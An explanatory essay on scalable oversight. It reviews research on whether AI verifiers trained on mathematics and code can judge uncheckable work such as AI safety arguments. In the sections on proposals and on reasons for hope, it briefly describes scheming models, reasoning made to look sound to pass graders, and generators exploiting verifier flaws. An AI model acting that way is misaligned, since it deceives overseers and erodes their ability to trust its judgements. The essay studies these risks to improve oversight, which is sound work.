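# Verifiers trained on checkable problems as overseers of work that cannot be checked

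## What is the plan, and what must be true for it to work?

A verifier is an AI model that judges whether another model's output is correct or sound. Developers train verifiers mostly on mathematics and computer code, because outputs in those fields can be checked independently with reference answers, test suites or formal proof checkers. AI systems increasingly do work that has no such check, and people cannot reliably judge much of it unaided. Methods for supervising this work are called scalable oversight. One family of proposals would train a verifier on problems whose answers people can check, then rely on its judgments for the rest.

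Suppose a laboratory has trained a verifier on tens of thousands of solved mathematics problems, and that it finds errors in solutions to new problems with good accuracy. The laboratory must now decide whether to release a new AI system it has built. Its staff, with help from older AI systems, have written a long argument that the new system is safe. In one step, they reason that because the system misbehaved in none of 3,000 test conversations, it very probably misbehaves less than 0.1 per cent of the time in conversations of that kind. In a later step, they claim that conversations after release will resemble the tests closely enough for the figure to still apply. The staff give the whole argument to the verifier, which returns a score of 0.93.

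The step about the 3,000 conversations is ordinary statistics, and a verifier trained on mathematics might well notice an error in it. The step about conversations after release is a judgement about the world, and about a system that may behave differently once the tests are over, with no solution sheet to check it against. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the end product of such work an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Whether the staff have any reason to trust the 0.93 depends on how the verifier arrived at it.

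### Verifiers, generators and answer keys

A verifier judges the outputs of a model called the generator. The answer key is whatever settles correctness independently of the verifier. A task is checkable if an answer key can be obtained at acceptable cost and in time, and uncheckable otherwise.

Verifiers come in two main designs. An outcome verifier, or outcome reward model (ORM), learns only from whether final answers were right, and gives one score to the whole solution. A step verifier, or process reward model (PRM), scores each step of a chain of reasoning. In *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, the outcome model is given a problem and a solution, is asked whether the answer is correct, and outputs yes or no. The step model is given the same problem and solution, marks each step correct or incorrect, and then gives an overall verdict. A variant of the step model writes out its reasoning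 before each mark.

The name includes "reward" because developers also use these scores to train generators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the trade-off between outcome and step rewards. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain where an answer key exists, but they don't show which step caused the success or failure. Step rewards give denser feedback, but they take more work to collect and are easier for a generator to exploit if the designers have specified them badly. Like much of the literature, the textbook also uses "verifier" for the mechanical comparison of an answer with the key. The distinction matters because a trained model's accuracy depends on what it has learnt, whereas a comparison with a sound key is right by construction.

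Step verifiers are attractive for oversight because a safety argument has no final number to check, so it has to be judged mostly by its steps. *VersaPRM* (2025) requires each step to be correct, logical and consistent with the steps before it, a standard that is not specific to mathematics.

### From step scores to a verdict

A step verifier gives each step of a solution a score between 0 and 1, and developers must combine these into one score for the whole solution. *VersaPRM* describes taking the lowest score, the last score, or the average. Some developers multiply the scores instead.

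A small example shows how much hangs on the choice. A ticket costs £15 and the seller takes 20 per cent off, so the new price is £12. A generator writes five solutions of three steps each. All five correctly compute the discount as £3. Two subtract it. The other three add it, and then reach £18 by faultless addition. A step verifier might score them like this (the numbers are invented):

| Solution | Answer | Step scores | Lowest | Last | Average |
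| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | £12 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| B | £12 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C | £18 | 0.90, 0.20, 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| D | £18 | 0.80, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| E | £18 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Majority voting takes the most frequent final answer and needs no verifier. Here it picks £18, by three votes to two, and is wrong.

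Weighted majority voting counts each solution in proportion to its verifier score. If solution *i* ends in answer *aᵢ* and has the score *vᵢ*, the winner is the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} v_i$$

If each solution is weighted by its lowest step score, £12 wins by 1.5 to 0.7. If the weight is the average step score, £18 wins by 1.78 to 1.67, because three mediocre solutions outweigh two good ones. £18 also wins if the weight is the last step score. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) states the rule slightly differently, as an answer's frequency times a smoothed mean of the scores. In that paper, the same model generates and scores the solutions.

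Best-of-N sampling generates N solutions and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. It keeps solution A, which is correct, when each solution is ranked by its lowest or average step score, but it keeps solution C when only the last step's score counts. C's final step is correct arithmetic based on an earlier mistake.

The last score can still be a good rule, depending on what a verifier's scores mean, as *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains. If people or another language model labelled the training steps right or wrong, a score is the probability that a step is correct, and the lowest score or the product makes sense. Many developers instead use Monte Carlo estimation, which is cheaper. They let a generator continue from each step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. A score then estimates the chance of success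 from that step onwards, and the last score already covers the whole solution. The paper found that the last score clearly beat the product and the minimum for verifiers with Monte Carlo labels, but did worse than both for the others. Monte Carlo labels have a drawback for oversight, though, because they exist only for problems with an answer key and train the verifier to predict a match with that key. It is hard to say what such a prediction means for an argument without a key.

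Benchmarks in this field typically use dozens of samples per problem. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), for instance, drew 64 solutions per problem from one of its generators on a set of 500 competition problems, and scored them by the product or the minimum, depending on the verifier. The laboratory cannot use voting, because voting needs short answers that a program can match and count, and long arguments have none. Best-of-N only ranks solutions, but the laboratory needs a yes or no on a single argument, which requires a threshold. In a separate test of error-finding, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* set the threshold for some of its verifiers at whatever value gave the best results on a labelled set of mathematics problems. Without labels, the laboratory has no basis for setting a threshold or judging whether a score of 0.93 is high.

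A safety argument is also rarely a single chain of reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues stress that its pieces of evidence share assumptions, so the conclusion may be much too confident even if every piece is sound. Applying the three rules above would not reveal this problem.

### Why a task may have no answer key

"Uncheckable" covers several situations, and they differ in how much a laboratory can do about them.

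Some questions have no answer key. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023), who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, gave the example of economic policy, saying he did not know whether anyone has a good system for working out which policy is good. There is also no answer key for what a set of experiments implies about a future AI system. Researchers call tasks fuzzy when they lack clear evaluation criteria. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Oversight is harder on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

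In other cases, an answer key could be produced, but it would take too much work. A language model can write an entire code base, and a long enough audit would find most of its faults, but as Leike pointed out, people are not good at finding all the bugs even in code that other people wrote. Fully auditing everything a model produces would use up the labour that the model was supposed to save.

Some answer keys arrive too late. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin (2026) gives the example of judging whether a research idea is good. That is hard to assess in isolation, but in AI capabilities research, benchmark results eventually show the answer.

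Griffin worries most about keys that would be dangerous to obtain. He describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is very informative but could kill them, while testing it in a petri dish endangers nobody but may not measure what matters. For some work, developers can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones. A developer who wants an AI system that makes money can test it on a virtual trading account, then on a real one, then on a company, and learn something at each stage at tolerable risk. Griffin doubts that this is possible for research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence and then correct its training after the catastrophe.

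When work goes unchecked only because checking is expensive or slow, a laboratory can still do spot checks. It can pay for a full audit of a small random sample, or wait for last year's predictions to resolve, and so learn how often its verifier errs. It can't do this when no answer key exists or when getting one would be unsafe. The decision to release a system is mostly of this kind. Events would eventually show whether the tests had been representative, but only after the system had been released.

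### Who proposes to rely on transfer

Leike described the central idea in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post that accompanied his team's 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalization. In this approach, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. Leike considers hard questions whose answers people do not know. To get true answers, one might train a large model to "generalize the concept 'truth' from a set of other questions that humans can answer". People's labels on those other questions may be less accurate than the model's own best answers. The aim is to draw out what the model can already do, as if it had been trained on the true answers. Many of the combinations with scalable oversight that he lists use a verifier, in the form of a reward model trained in this way.

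He preferred to use the method alongside others, for example as a second opinion on a model that people had trained by different means. He called applying it to tasks that nobody can evaluate a "leap of faith on generalization" and wrote that he was not a fan of taking it. A superhuman model would probably understand when its overseers were taking the leap, which makes this a natural moment for it to turn on them.

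Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposes a similar plan for automating research in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). Because developers want AI agents to do a lot of work that the developers cannot evaluate, he argues, they must "rely on agents to generalize from 'easy-to-grade' to 'hard-to-grade' tasks". His training procedure grades an agent's conduct, such as whether it updates sensibly on evidence and identifies the important uncertainties, more than its conclusions. Graders should work on questions about which they have no strong prior opinion, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment. The developer trains several agents under slightly different conditions and treats them as a parliament of advisers. The parliament does the equivalent of many months of human research and debate before answering a question like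 "should we deploy a model?"

Clymer requires only that the scheme produce better conclusions than people would otherwise have reached, so some bias and error is tolerable. He says it fails if the agents are egregiously misaligned at the start or become so as the work gets more complex. An agent that has learnt to make its reasoning look reasonable to people could pass all the easy tasks and then tell politicians whatever suits the prevailing ideology. A commenter under the post raised a difficulty close to Leike's, that an agent can tell original research from work that people know how to grade unless developers severely restrict what it knows.

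Leike starts from questions that people can answer, and Clymer from research that people can grade. Both sets are broader than mathematics, so neither proposal is quite the scheme in the opening example. The version that relies most on checkable work suggests that training on an ever wider range of largely verifiable tasks will carry over to all other tasks, including fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this suggestion to a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but they doubt it. Researchers at Anthropic have expressed a related hope. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would "unlock bootstrapping" on problems whose outcomes nobody can grade.

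Leike, one of that paper's authors and now at Anthropic, has since argued that verifiers may not need to generalise so far. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he concedes that his team has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. But he thinks researchers can make much of alignment research measurable and will be able to understand the work of an automated researcher at roughly their own level. If he is right, a verifier would have to judge alone only later, or only for a smaller part of the work. I think the release decision would still fall in that part.

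### Why the plan might work

The main reason for hope is that judging is often easier than producing. Leike made the general case in his 2023 talk. Computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose between smartphones they could not build. He acknowledged exceptions, most obviously cryptography, where encrypting a message is far easier than breaking the encryption. But he claimed that research, including alignment research, follows the rule. Otherwise, he argued, people could not convince anyone else of a good idea, and everyone would have to think of it for themselves.

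Leike also offers a rough measurement from experiments with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. His team observed a gap of about two to three orders of magnitude of training compute between what its workers could write and what they could evaluate. The measurement used human judges and everyday requests from OpenAI's customers at the time, so it is weak evidence about how well a trained verifier would judge a safety argument.

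In the talk's bug example, an assistant points to a line of code and an input that breaks it, and a programmer can confirm the fault in minutes. It is harder to confirm that no faults remain, as the claim "this system is safe" requires. Leike proposes that AI assistants search for flaws and people confirm them, with further assistants helping to judge the first ones. He acknowledges that it is hard to know on which tasks the assistants can be trusted, and that a system under pressure to please its judges will tend towards proposals whose flaws are hard to find. Clymer reports an objection from critics of automated safety research that grading work may be only slightly easier than doing it. In 2021, for example, well-informed people followed a long debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would advance, and came away unsure who was right.

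Clymer also argues that agents unable to generalize from month-long projects to much harder ones are not yet catastrophically dangerous, and that agents that can will have the skill needed for hard research. This leaves open whether those agents will report what they find. A verifier could have the same problem, since it may know enough to spot an error and still have learnt to score something else, such as how closely an argument resembles the ones its graders liked.

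Leike's remaining reason for optimism is that lies are hard to keep consistent. Overseers can ask the same question in several ways, break a task into parts and compare the results, or compare a model's claims with those of a copy trained on human labels. A model that passes enough of these checks is either truthful or, in the words of *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, "an incredibly consistent liar". These checks work best against deliberate deception. They could miss an honest mistake that runs through all of a model's judgements, because it would also be consistent.

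### Five conditions

For the 0.93 to mean anything, the verifier must stay accurate through several changes at once. Researchers can study most of them on checkable tasks, by withholding the answer key during training and bringing it out afterwards to grade the verifier. The absence of a key is the exception, because an experiment that ends by consulting one has only imitated that condition. Success under each change separately would also leave open what happens when they coincide, as they do in the release decision. The verifier must stay accurate when:

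1. The subject changes. A verifier that learnt from mathematics has to tell good steps from bad in biology, law or safety reasoning, where a step may turn on a fact about the world as much as on deduction.

2. The problems get harder. People can label only what they can solve or check, so the plan needs easy-to-hard transfer: training on problems within their reach and relying on the result for harder problems of the same kind.

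3. The labels come from judges weaker than the verifier itself. It has to learn what the judges were trying to identify and leave their mistakes behind. The usual measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with true labels.

4. There is no answer key. The verifier has to be right about work whose quality nothing else settles, and its users need some ground for believing that it is.

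5. Developers train models to satisfy it. A generator that earns reward from the verifier's score will drift towards whatever the verifier wrongly approves of, so accuracy on ordinary outputs is not enough. When Leike set out his version of the plan, he noted that his team had not yet studied how well such a verifier holds up under this pressure.

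## Do step verifiers trained on mathematics work in other subjects?

A change of subject is the easiest of the five conditions to test, because universities set exams in almost every subject. A team can take a verifier trained only on mathematics, have it score solutions to questions in law or biology, and count how often the scores lead to the right answer. *VersaPRM* reports this test for 14 subjects. Its first experiments use verifiers trained on mathematics, and the team later trained the multi-subject verifier that gives the paper its name.

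### Fourteen subjects

The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The team drew 150 at random from each subject and removed 41 duplicates, more than half of them in biology. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote 128 solutions to each question. The main comparison, which uses 16 solutions per question, is between plain majority voting and majority voting weighted by each solution's lowest step score.

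The paper singles out two verifiers of about 7 billion parameters each. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM was trained on PRM800K, a large set of mathematics solutions with human-labelled steps, and Math-Shepherd was trained on Monte Carlo labels. The table shows how many percentage points each added to majority voting. The last column converts Qwen's gain into a number of questions.

| Subject | Questions | Majority voting (%) | Gain, Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | Gain, Math-Shepherd | Qwen's gain in questions |
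| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 150 | 62.40 | +4.80 | +1.73 | 7.2 |
| Physics | 150 | 58.53 | +2.94 | +3.34 | 4.4 |
| Chemistry | 150 | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.46 | 3.0 |
| Business | 149 | 61.34 | +1.68 | +0.87 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 150 | 51.67 | +1.46 | −0.60 | 2.2 |
| Psychology | 150 | 61.60 | +0.67 | −0.13 | 1.0 |
| Other | 150 | 55.53 | +0.54 | −0.06 | 0.8 |
| Economics | 149 | 62.00 | +0.53 | +0.33 | 0.8 |
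| Law | 145 | 35.93 | +0.35 | +1.31 | 0.5 |
| Philosophy | 149 | 44.83 | +0.34 | −0.13 | 0.5 |
| Computer science | 150 | 55.80 | +0.33 | +0.27 | 0.5 |
| Biology | 127 | 75.38 | +0.31 | 0.00 | 0.4 |
| History | 150 | 49.20 | +0.20 | +0.67 | 0.3 |
| Health | 140 | 63.36 | +0.14 | +0.57 | 0.2 |
| All except mathematics | 1,909 | 56.61 | +0.71 | +0.40 | 13.6 |

Qwen's gain is largest in mathematics, smaller in physics and chemistry, and close to zero in most other subjects. Computer science gains less than psychology, even though the team counts it as adjacent to mathematics. Business gains more than engineering, perhaps because many business questions require calculation.

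Three other mathematics-trained verifiers in the paper's full results look similar. Averaged over all subjects except mathematics, the five verifiers gained between 0.21 and 1.10 points. The team trained the best one itself on PRM800K, starting from a general Llama model.

The team's own verifier, which was also trained on labelled solutions in the other subjects, gained 3.68 points outside mathematics under the same test, with 4.30 in philosophy and 7.93 in law. The mathematics-trained verifiers therefore gained little because they mostly missed the correct solutions among the 16, not because there were too few to find.

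### What 150 questions can show

On the 149 philosophy questions, majority voting's 44.83 per cent equals 66.8 correct answers and Qwen's 45.17 per cent equals 67.3, so the gain of 0.34 points is half a question. These counts aren't whole numbers, so the scores must be averages. In nearly every subject the scores come out at tenths of a question, as they would if the team had drawn 16 of the 128 solutions ten times and averaged the results.

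Averaging of this kind reduces the effect of chance in sampling solutions, but not in selecting questions. An accuracy of 45 per cent on 149 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so a different 149 philosophy questions could easily have given 41 or 49 per cent.

The difference between two voting rules is less noisy than either score, because both rules face the same questions. Only questions that exactly one rule gets right can move it. Suppose weighted voting alone is right on *b* questions out of *n*, and majority voting alone is right on *c*. Then, for small gains,

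$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

The table of results doesn't include *b* and *c*, so their total has to be assumed. If exactly one rule is right on 6 per cent of the questions, or about nine in philosophy, the standard error is 2 points and the 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from roughly −3.6 to +4.3 points. The verifier might be slightly harmful in philosophy or nearly as useful as in mathematics, and this sample is too small to show which. Averaging over several draws would narrow the interval somewhat, but not enough to show that a gain of half a question is more than chance.

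Even the mathematics result could be due to chance. If the net gain of seven questions came from eleven wins and four losses, fifteen fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 12 per cent of the time.

Pooling the subjects gives a much clearer result. Over the 1,909 questions outside mathematics, Qwen gains 0.71 points, or about 14 questions, and on the same assumption the interval runs from −0.4 to +1.8 points. The gain is above zero in all 13 subjects, and the chance of 13 fair coin tosses all coming up heads is 1 in 8,192. So the verifier probably helps a little outside mathematics, but an average gain near 4.8 points is very unlikely. Without the four subjects that the team counts as adjacent to mathematics, the gain falls to 0.40 points, or about five questions in 1,309.

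The abstract of *VersaPRM* compares its own verifier's gain in law, 7.9 per cent, with a gain of 1.3 per cent for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, but the table lists Qwen's gain as 0.35. Most likely somebody copied the wrong column rather than a result for a different number of samples, because the table shows the 7.9 at 16 solutions per question, and Math-Shepherd's gain at 16 solutions is 1.31. The version published at a 2025 conference has the same 1.3 in its abstract. The two values for Qwen differ by about one and a half questions, so the argument doesn't depend on which is right.

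### Without the vote

Weighted voting is a lenient test because a verifier that has learnt nothing useful about a subject can still match majority voting. If it gave every solution the same score, for example, the two methods would choose the same answer. Best-of-N is stricter because it ignores how often the generator reached each answer.

In *VersaPRM*, open-source mathematics verifiers used for best-of-N selection did not beat majority voting in either the subjects adjacent to mathematics or the remaining subjects. The team's own verifier beat majority voting in every group. The team found similar trends when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions.

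A verifier that loses to majority voting may still do better than choosing one of the solutions blindly. But the laboratory in the opening example cannot use voting, so best-of-N is the closer test for it, and the mathematics verifiers did worse on that test.

### From mathematics to code

The most favourable evidence concerns code. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, 2025) trained one step verifier on mathematics and another on programming problems. Both started from Qwen2.5-72B, a general model about ten times the size of the verifiers above. They used each verifier to pick among programs that three generators had written for four coding benchmarks, and checked the picks against tests that a correct program must pass.

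Each cell below gives the percentages of problems solved with majority voting, with the mathematics-trained verifier, and with the code-trained verifier, in that order. The first two generators wrote eight programs per problem and the third wrote four.

| Generator | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.5 / 86.0 / 84.2 | 73.7 / 77.3 / 78.6 | 15.6 / 22.6 / 18.7 | 50.7 / 54.2 / 52.3 |
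| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.8 / 91.5 / 89.0 | 77.6 / 78.8 / 78.4 | 28.2 / 30.3 / 29.7 | 59.4 / 60.1 / 60.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 86.8 / 89.6 / 86.0 | 76.0 / 76.2 / 79.6 | 40.1 / 41.9 / 41.9 | 54.6 / 54.2 / 53.1 |

The mathematics-trained verifier beat majority voting in 11 of the 12 comparisons. More surprisingly, it beat the code-trained verifier in eight, tied in two, and lost only on MBPP+ with two of the generators. On LiveCodeBench with the smallest generator, it raised the score from 15.6 to 22.6, while the code-trained verifier reached 18.7. Chen and colleagues describe "robust cross-domain generalization" in their abstract, which they kept for the 2026 conference version.

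This table is weak evidence for such a strong claim. It has no error bars, and majority voting is a weak baseline here. Two correct programs seldom look alike, so voting often has little to count. On LiveCodeBench, it raised the smallest generator's score only from 14.2 to 15.6. Majority voting is much harder to beat on multiple-choice questions, where every solution ends in one of a few letters.

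Differences in label quality may also have affected the comparison between the two verifiers. Chen and colleagues filtered their mathematics data, keeping only steps where several language models agreed on where the error was. A language model also labelled the code data, but the description of that data mentions no such filter. If the mathematics labels were cleaner, the mathematics-trained verifier could do better on code even if mathematics is not especially good preparation for it.

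The gain also shrinks as the generators improve, and strong generators matter most for oversight. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the mathematics-trained verifier added about 4.7 points to majority voting for the 7B generator, 2.4 for the 32B one, and 1.1 for QwQ, a reasoning model. For QwQ, the verifier had only four programs to choose from, which may account for part of the last drop.

Chen and colleagues also tried to explain why the verifier works outside mathematics. They compared the internal activity that different answers produce in a reference model, and found that answers the mathematics-trained verifier had picked in mathematics and in code resembled each other slightly more than unselected answers did. In one of their examples, the verifier gave high scores to passages where the generator went back over its own work. This is often a sign of sound reasoning, but a generator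 can also appear to check its work without really doing so. The similarity between answers doesn't show whether the verifier had learnt to reward sound reasoning or only the appearance of checking.

This result is hard to reconcile with the gain of only 0.33 points in computer science on MMLU-Pro. The multiple-choice questions may depend more on facts, whereas writing a program is closer to solving a mathematics problem. The verifiers also differ in size by a factor of ten, and a 72-billion-parameter general model has probably learnt a lot about code before it is trained to judge mathematics. Testing the same model as a judge without that training would have helped to separate what it learnt from mathematics from what it already knew, but the comparison doesn't include this test.

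### Does step training bring an advantage elsewhere?

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained verifiers of 9 and 32 billion parameters on general conversation, mathematics and code. One version of each learnt only from outcome labels. The other also learnt from labels on individual steps, but only in mathematics, where the team could generate them automatically. Because this second version had some outcome training in the other subjects, it had an easier task than a verifier trained only on mathematics.

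When choosing among 64 solutions, the step verifier beat the outcome verifier on mathematics at both 9B and 32B. The 9B step verifier also did better on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, but it did worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At 32B, the step verifier did better on GPQA and worse on LiveCodeBench.

If step training in mathematics had taught a general skill of judging reasoning, we would expect some advantage in both fields at both sizes. The reversal looks more like noise with no real advantage behind it, though two sizes and two benchmarks are too few to be sure. The smaller step verifier was particularly unreliable on GPQA, and on both benchmarks, giving the verifiers more solutions to choose from sometimes lowered the score. Because of this problem, Hou and colleagues used only outcome verifiers when they trained generators.

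### A new database is enough

A verifier can lose accuracy even when the subject stays the same. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, studied systems that turn an ordinary question, such as how many customers ordered twice last year, into a database query in SQL. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as one a person wrote for the same question. Richardson tested transfer between databases, a much smaller change than from mathematics to law, and did not test transfer from mathematics.

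He measured the verifiers by AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{incorrect}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{incorrect}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The discount problem in the previous section had two correct solutions and three wrong ones, which gives six pairs of one correct and one wrong solution. Ranking by lowest step score puts the correct solution first in all six pairs, so the AUROC is 1. Ranking by the last step's score puts solution C, which scored 0.95, above both correct solutions, so only four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.67.

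Richardson's main test used 800 questions about eight databases, and GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each question. He trained four verifiers, ranging from a simple classifier to a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the resulting 6,400 labelled examples. On databases that had appeared in training, they scored between 0.77 and 0.80. When he held out each database in turn and trained on the other seven, scores on the held-out database fell to between 0.66 and 0.67. The largest verifier was the best on familiar databases but no better than the others on new ones.

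Part of that drop may come from how the scores were averaged. The scores for unseen databases are averages of eight separate AUROCs. GPT-4o, which Richardson used as a judge without any training, scored 0.770 when he pooled all the questions and 0.710 when he averaged database by database. If the scores for familiar databases are pooled, the averaging could explain up to half of the drop.

This problem doesn't affect the ranking among verifiers. Untrained GPT-4o scored higher than all four trained verifiers when averaged in the same way, and higher than the two fine-tuned ones on every individual database. A crude signal that needs no verifier, how often the generator repeats the same query, scored 0.675 on the pooled questions. The trained verifiers were useful only on databases they had been trained on.

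Richardson tried several remedies, but adding 20 more databases to the training set raised the score on unseen ones only to 0.68, and training a small verifier on a stronger judge's written reasoning lowered it to 0.56. Training on one benchmark and testing on another gave 0.71 in one direction and 0.67 in the other. He suspects that the verifiers learnt surface patterns in particular databases instead of how to reason about queries. The larger model transferred no better, which fits that suspicion.

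### Stronger verifiers

Most of these verifiers are small or old by 2026 standards, so the pattern might not hold for better ones. The evidence so far is split, depending on the kind of verifier.

Among verifiers trained to score steps in mathematics, larger ones do better, but the benefit disappears when the generator is strong. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025) tested the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on five multiple-choice law benchmarks. The generator proposed several next steps, the verifier scored them, and the search continued from the better ones. Compared with majority voting over the same number of samples, the 72B version improved results by 4.00 per cent for a 3B generator and by 2.00 per cent for an 8B one, but lowered them by 0.06 per cent for a 70B one.

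A 72B verifier may well be better at law than a 3B generator, so its help there needn't have come from its mathematical training. The gain disappeared with a 70B generator, which is close enough in size to remove most of that advantage. A 70B outcome verifier that the team had trained partly on legal data still added 1.20 per cent when used to choose among the 70B generator's answers. Among the smaller verifiers, the multi-subject one from *VersaPRM* consistently did better than the 7B mathematics one.

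There was also one large exception to the average. On a version of a law exam with 32 answer options, search with the 72B mathematics verifier beat majority voting by 12.4 per cent with the strongest generator. Romano and colleagues think votes scatter when there are many options, so a verifier can help more. This is encouraging for open-ended work, which has no fixed list of options. Accuracy on the exam was still poor, with about a fifth of the answers correct.

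In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) built verifiers from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They compared step and outcome verifiers, testing one version of each that scores directly and another that writes an assessment first. In mathematics, as in earlier work, step verifiers beat outcome verifiers when both scored directly. Across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, that advantage disappeared, and the outcome verifier that writes an assessment performed best overall.

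Lee and colleagues trained these verifiers on all 14 subjects, so they weren't testing transfer from mathematics. Their result is still relevant to the plan because much of the evidence for step verifiers comes from experiments in mathematics, and a laboratory that relied on that evidence could choose the wrong design for other work.

General reasoning models used as judges seem to do better. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on single fields judged their own solutions in several fields. The best judge had been trained to use software tools over many turns. When it judged the reasoning process, it scored 95.3 on competition mathematics, 99.4 on LiveCodeBench and 81.1 on GPQA. Training in one kind of work seems compatible with good judgement in others, though the judge scored well below its mathematics and code results in science.

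High accuracy is easier to reach when a model judges its own work and is usually right. If it solves 90 per cent of a set of problems, a judge that approves everything is 90 per cent accurate. AUROC avoids this problem, and on that measure strong general judges are good but far from reliable. In Richardson's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.776 without training on the task, about the same as GPT-4o. The two combined reached 0.822 because they made different mistakes.

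Richardson also checked whether the judges' scores could serve as probabilities, which matters for a laboratory that has to act on a score of 0.93. GPT-4o's raw scores differed from the actual share of correct queries by 0.32 on average, and Claude's by 0.21. The combination's scores differed by only 0.03, but he had fitted it on labelled queries from the same benchmark, which the laboratory could not do for its safety argument.

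These two 2026 studies support the idea that a strong general model can judge work in several fields without special training in each, which would help scalable oversight. But neither starts with a verifier trained only on mathematics, so they give little support to the plan of training a verifier on mathematics and expecting it to work in other subjects. Where researchers have tested that plan directly, it has worked best in code and physics and worst in subjects such as law, philosophy and history.

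### Every subject had an answer key

All of these experiments went beyond mathematics but still used problems with checkable answers. The law and philosophy questions had one correct option, the programs had test suites, and the database queries had a reference result. Researchers needed these to calculate gains and AUROCs.

The need for answer keys also limited the choice of questions. Benchmark writers include a multiple-choice philosophy question only if they agree on its answer, which excludes most of what philosophers argue about. Law exams likewise leave out many questions on which competent lawyers would disagree. Mathematics-trained verifiers therefore had their difficulties on the more settled parts of law and philosophy. Romano and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend even to open-ended legal questions, where they expect verification to be harder.

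Most of the tests also measured whether a verifier's scores led to the right final answer. A verifier gets full credit for preferring a solution that names the correct option, even if the solution's argument is bad. Success on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can judge the steps of a safety argument.

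## Why do they lose accuracy outside mathematics, and what restores it?

A step in an argument can fail because it doesn't follow from the steps before it, or because it relies on something false. A step verifier has to catch both faults, but training on mathematics prepares it much better to catch bad inferences than false premises.

### Valid steps and true premises

One math problem is to find the largest whole number *n* for which 1/3 + *n*/7 is less than 1. A solver subtracts 1/3 from both sides, multiplies by 7 to get *n* < 14/3, and concludes that *n* is 4. A verifier can check this with only the problem and the rules of arithmetic, because the answer is right if every step follows.

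*ContextPRM* (2025) includes a law exam question about a football fan who argues with three friends in a queue. One of them punches him, a fight breaks out, and one of the three hits him over the head with a bottle, but he doesn't know which one. The question is whether he can recover damages for the head injury from the man who punched him. One AI-written solution concludes that he can't, because he can't prove this man swung the bottle. The official answer is that he can, because the men were acting in concert, which makes each of them liable for what the others did.

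The solution assumes that a defendant is liable only for his own blows. That sounds reasonable, and nothing in the question contradicts it, so a verifier has no good reason to reject the solution unless it has learned the rule about acting in concert. Mathematical solutions also rely on outside premises, such as theorems cited without proof. But training on mathematics covers most of the theorems a verifier will need to check those solutions, while it doesn't cover tort law.

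This suggests two explanations for the weak results in law, philosophy and history. The verifiers may lack knowledge of these subjects, or they may have learnt to recognise good reasoning only in the form it takes in mathematics.

### More subjects, or a better-read model

The multi-subject verifier in *VersaPRM* began as a mathematics verifier, and its further training might have helped only by getting it used to the multiple-choice format. To test this, the team trained the same mathematics verifier on two smaller sets of the same size and format, one with only mathematics questions and the other with a random mixture of subjects. The mixture produced a better verifier outside mathematics, and a slightly better one even in mathematics.

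Familiarity with the format therefore can't explain the improvement. But the comparison wasn't quite even, because the starting verifier had already been trained on the large PRM800K set. A few thousand more mathematics solutions probably added less new information than the same number from law or biology.

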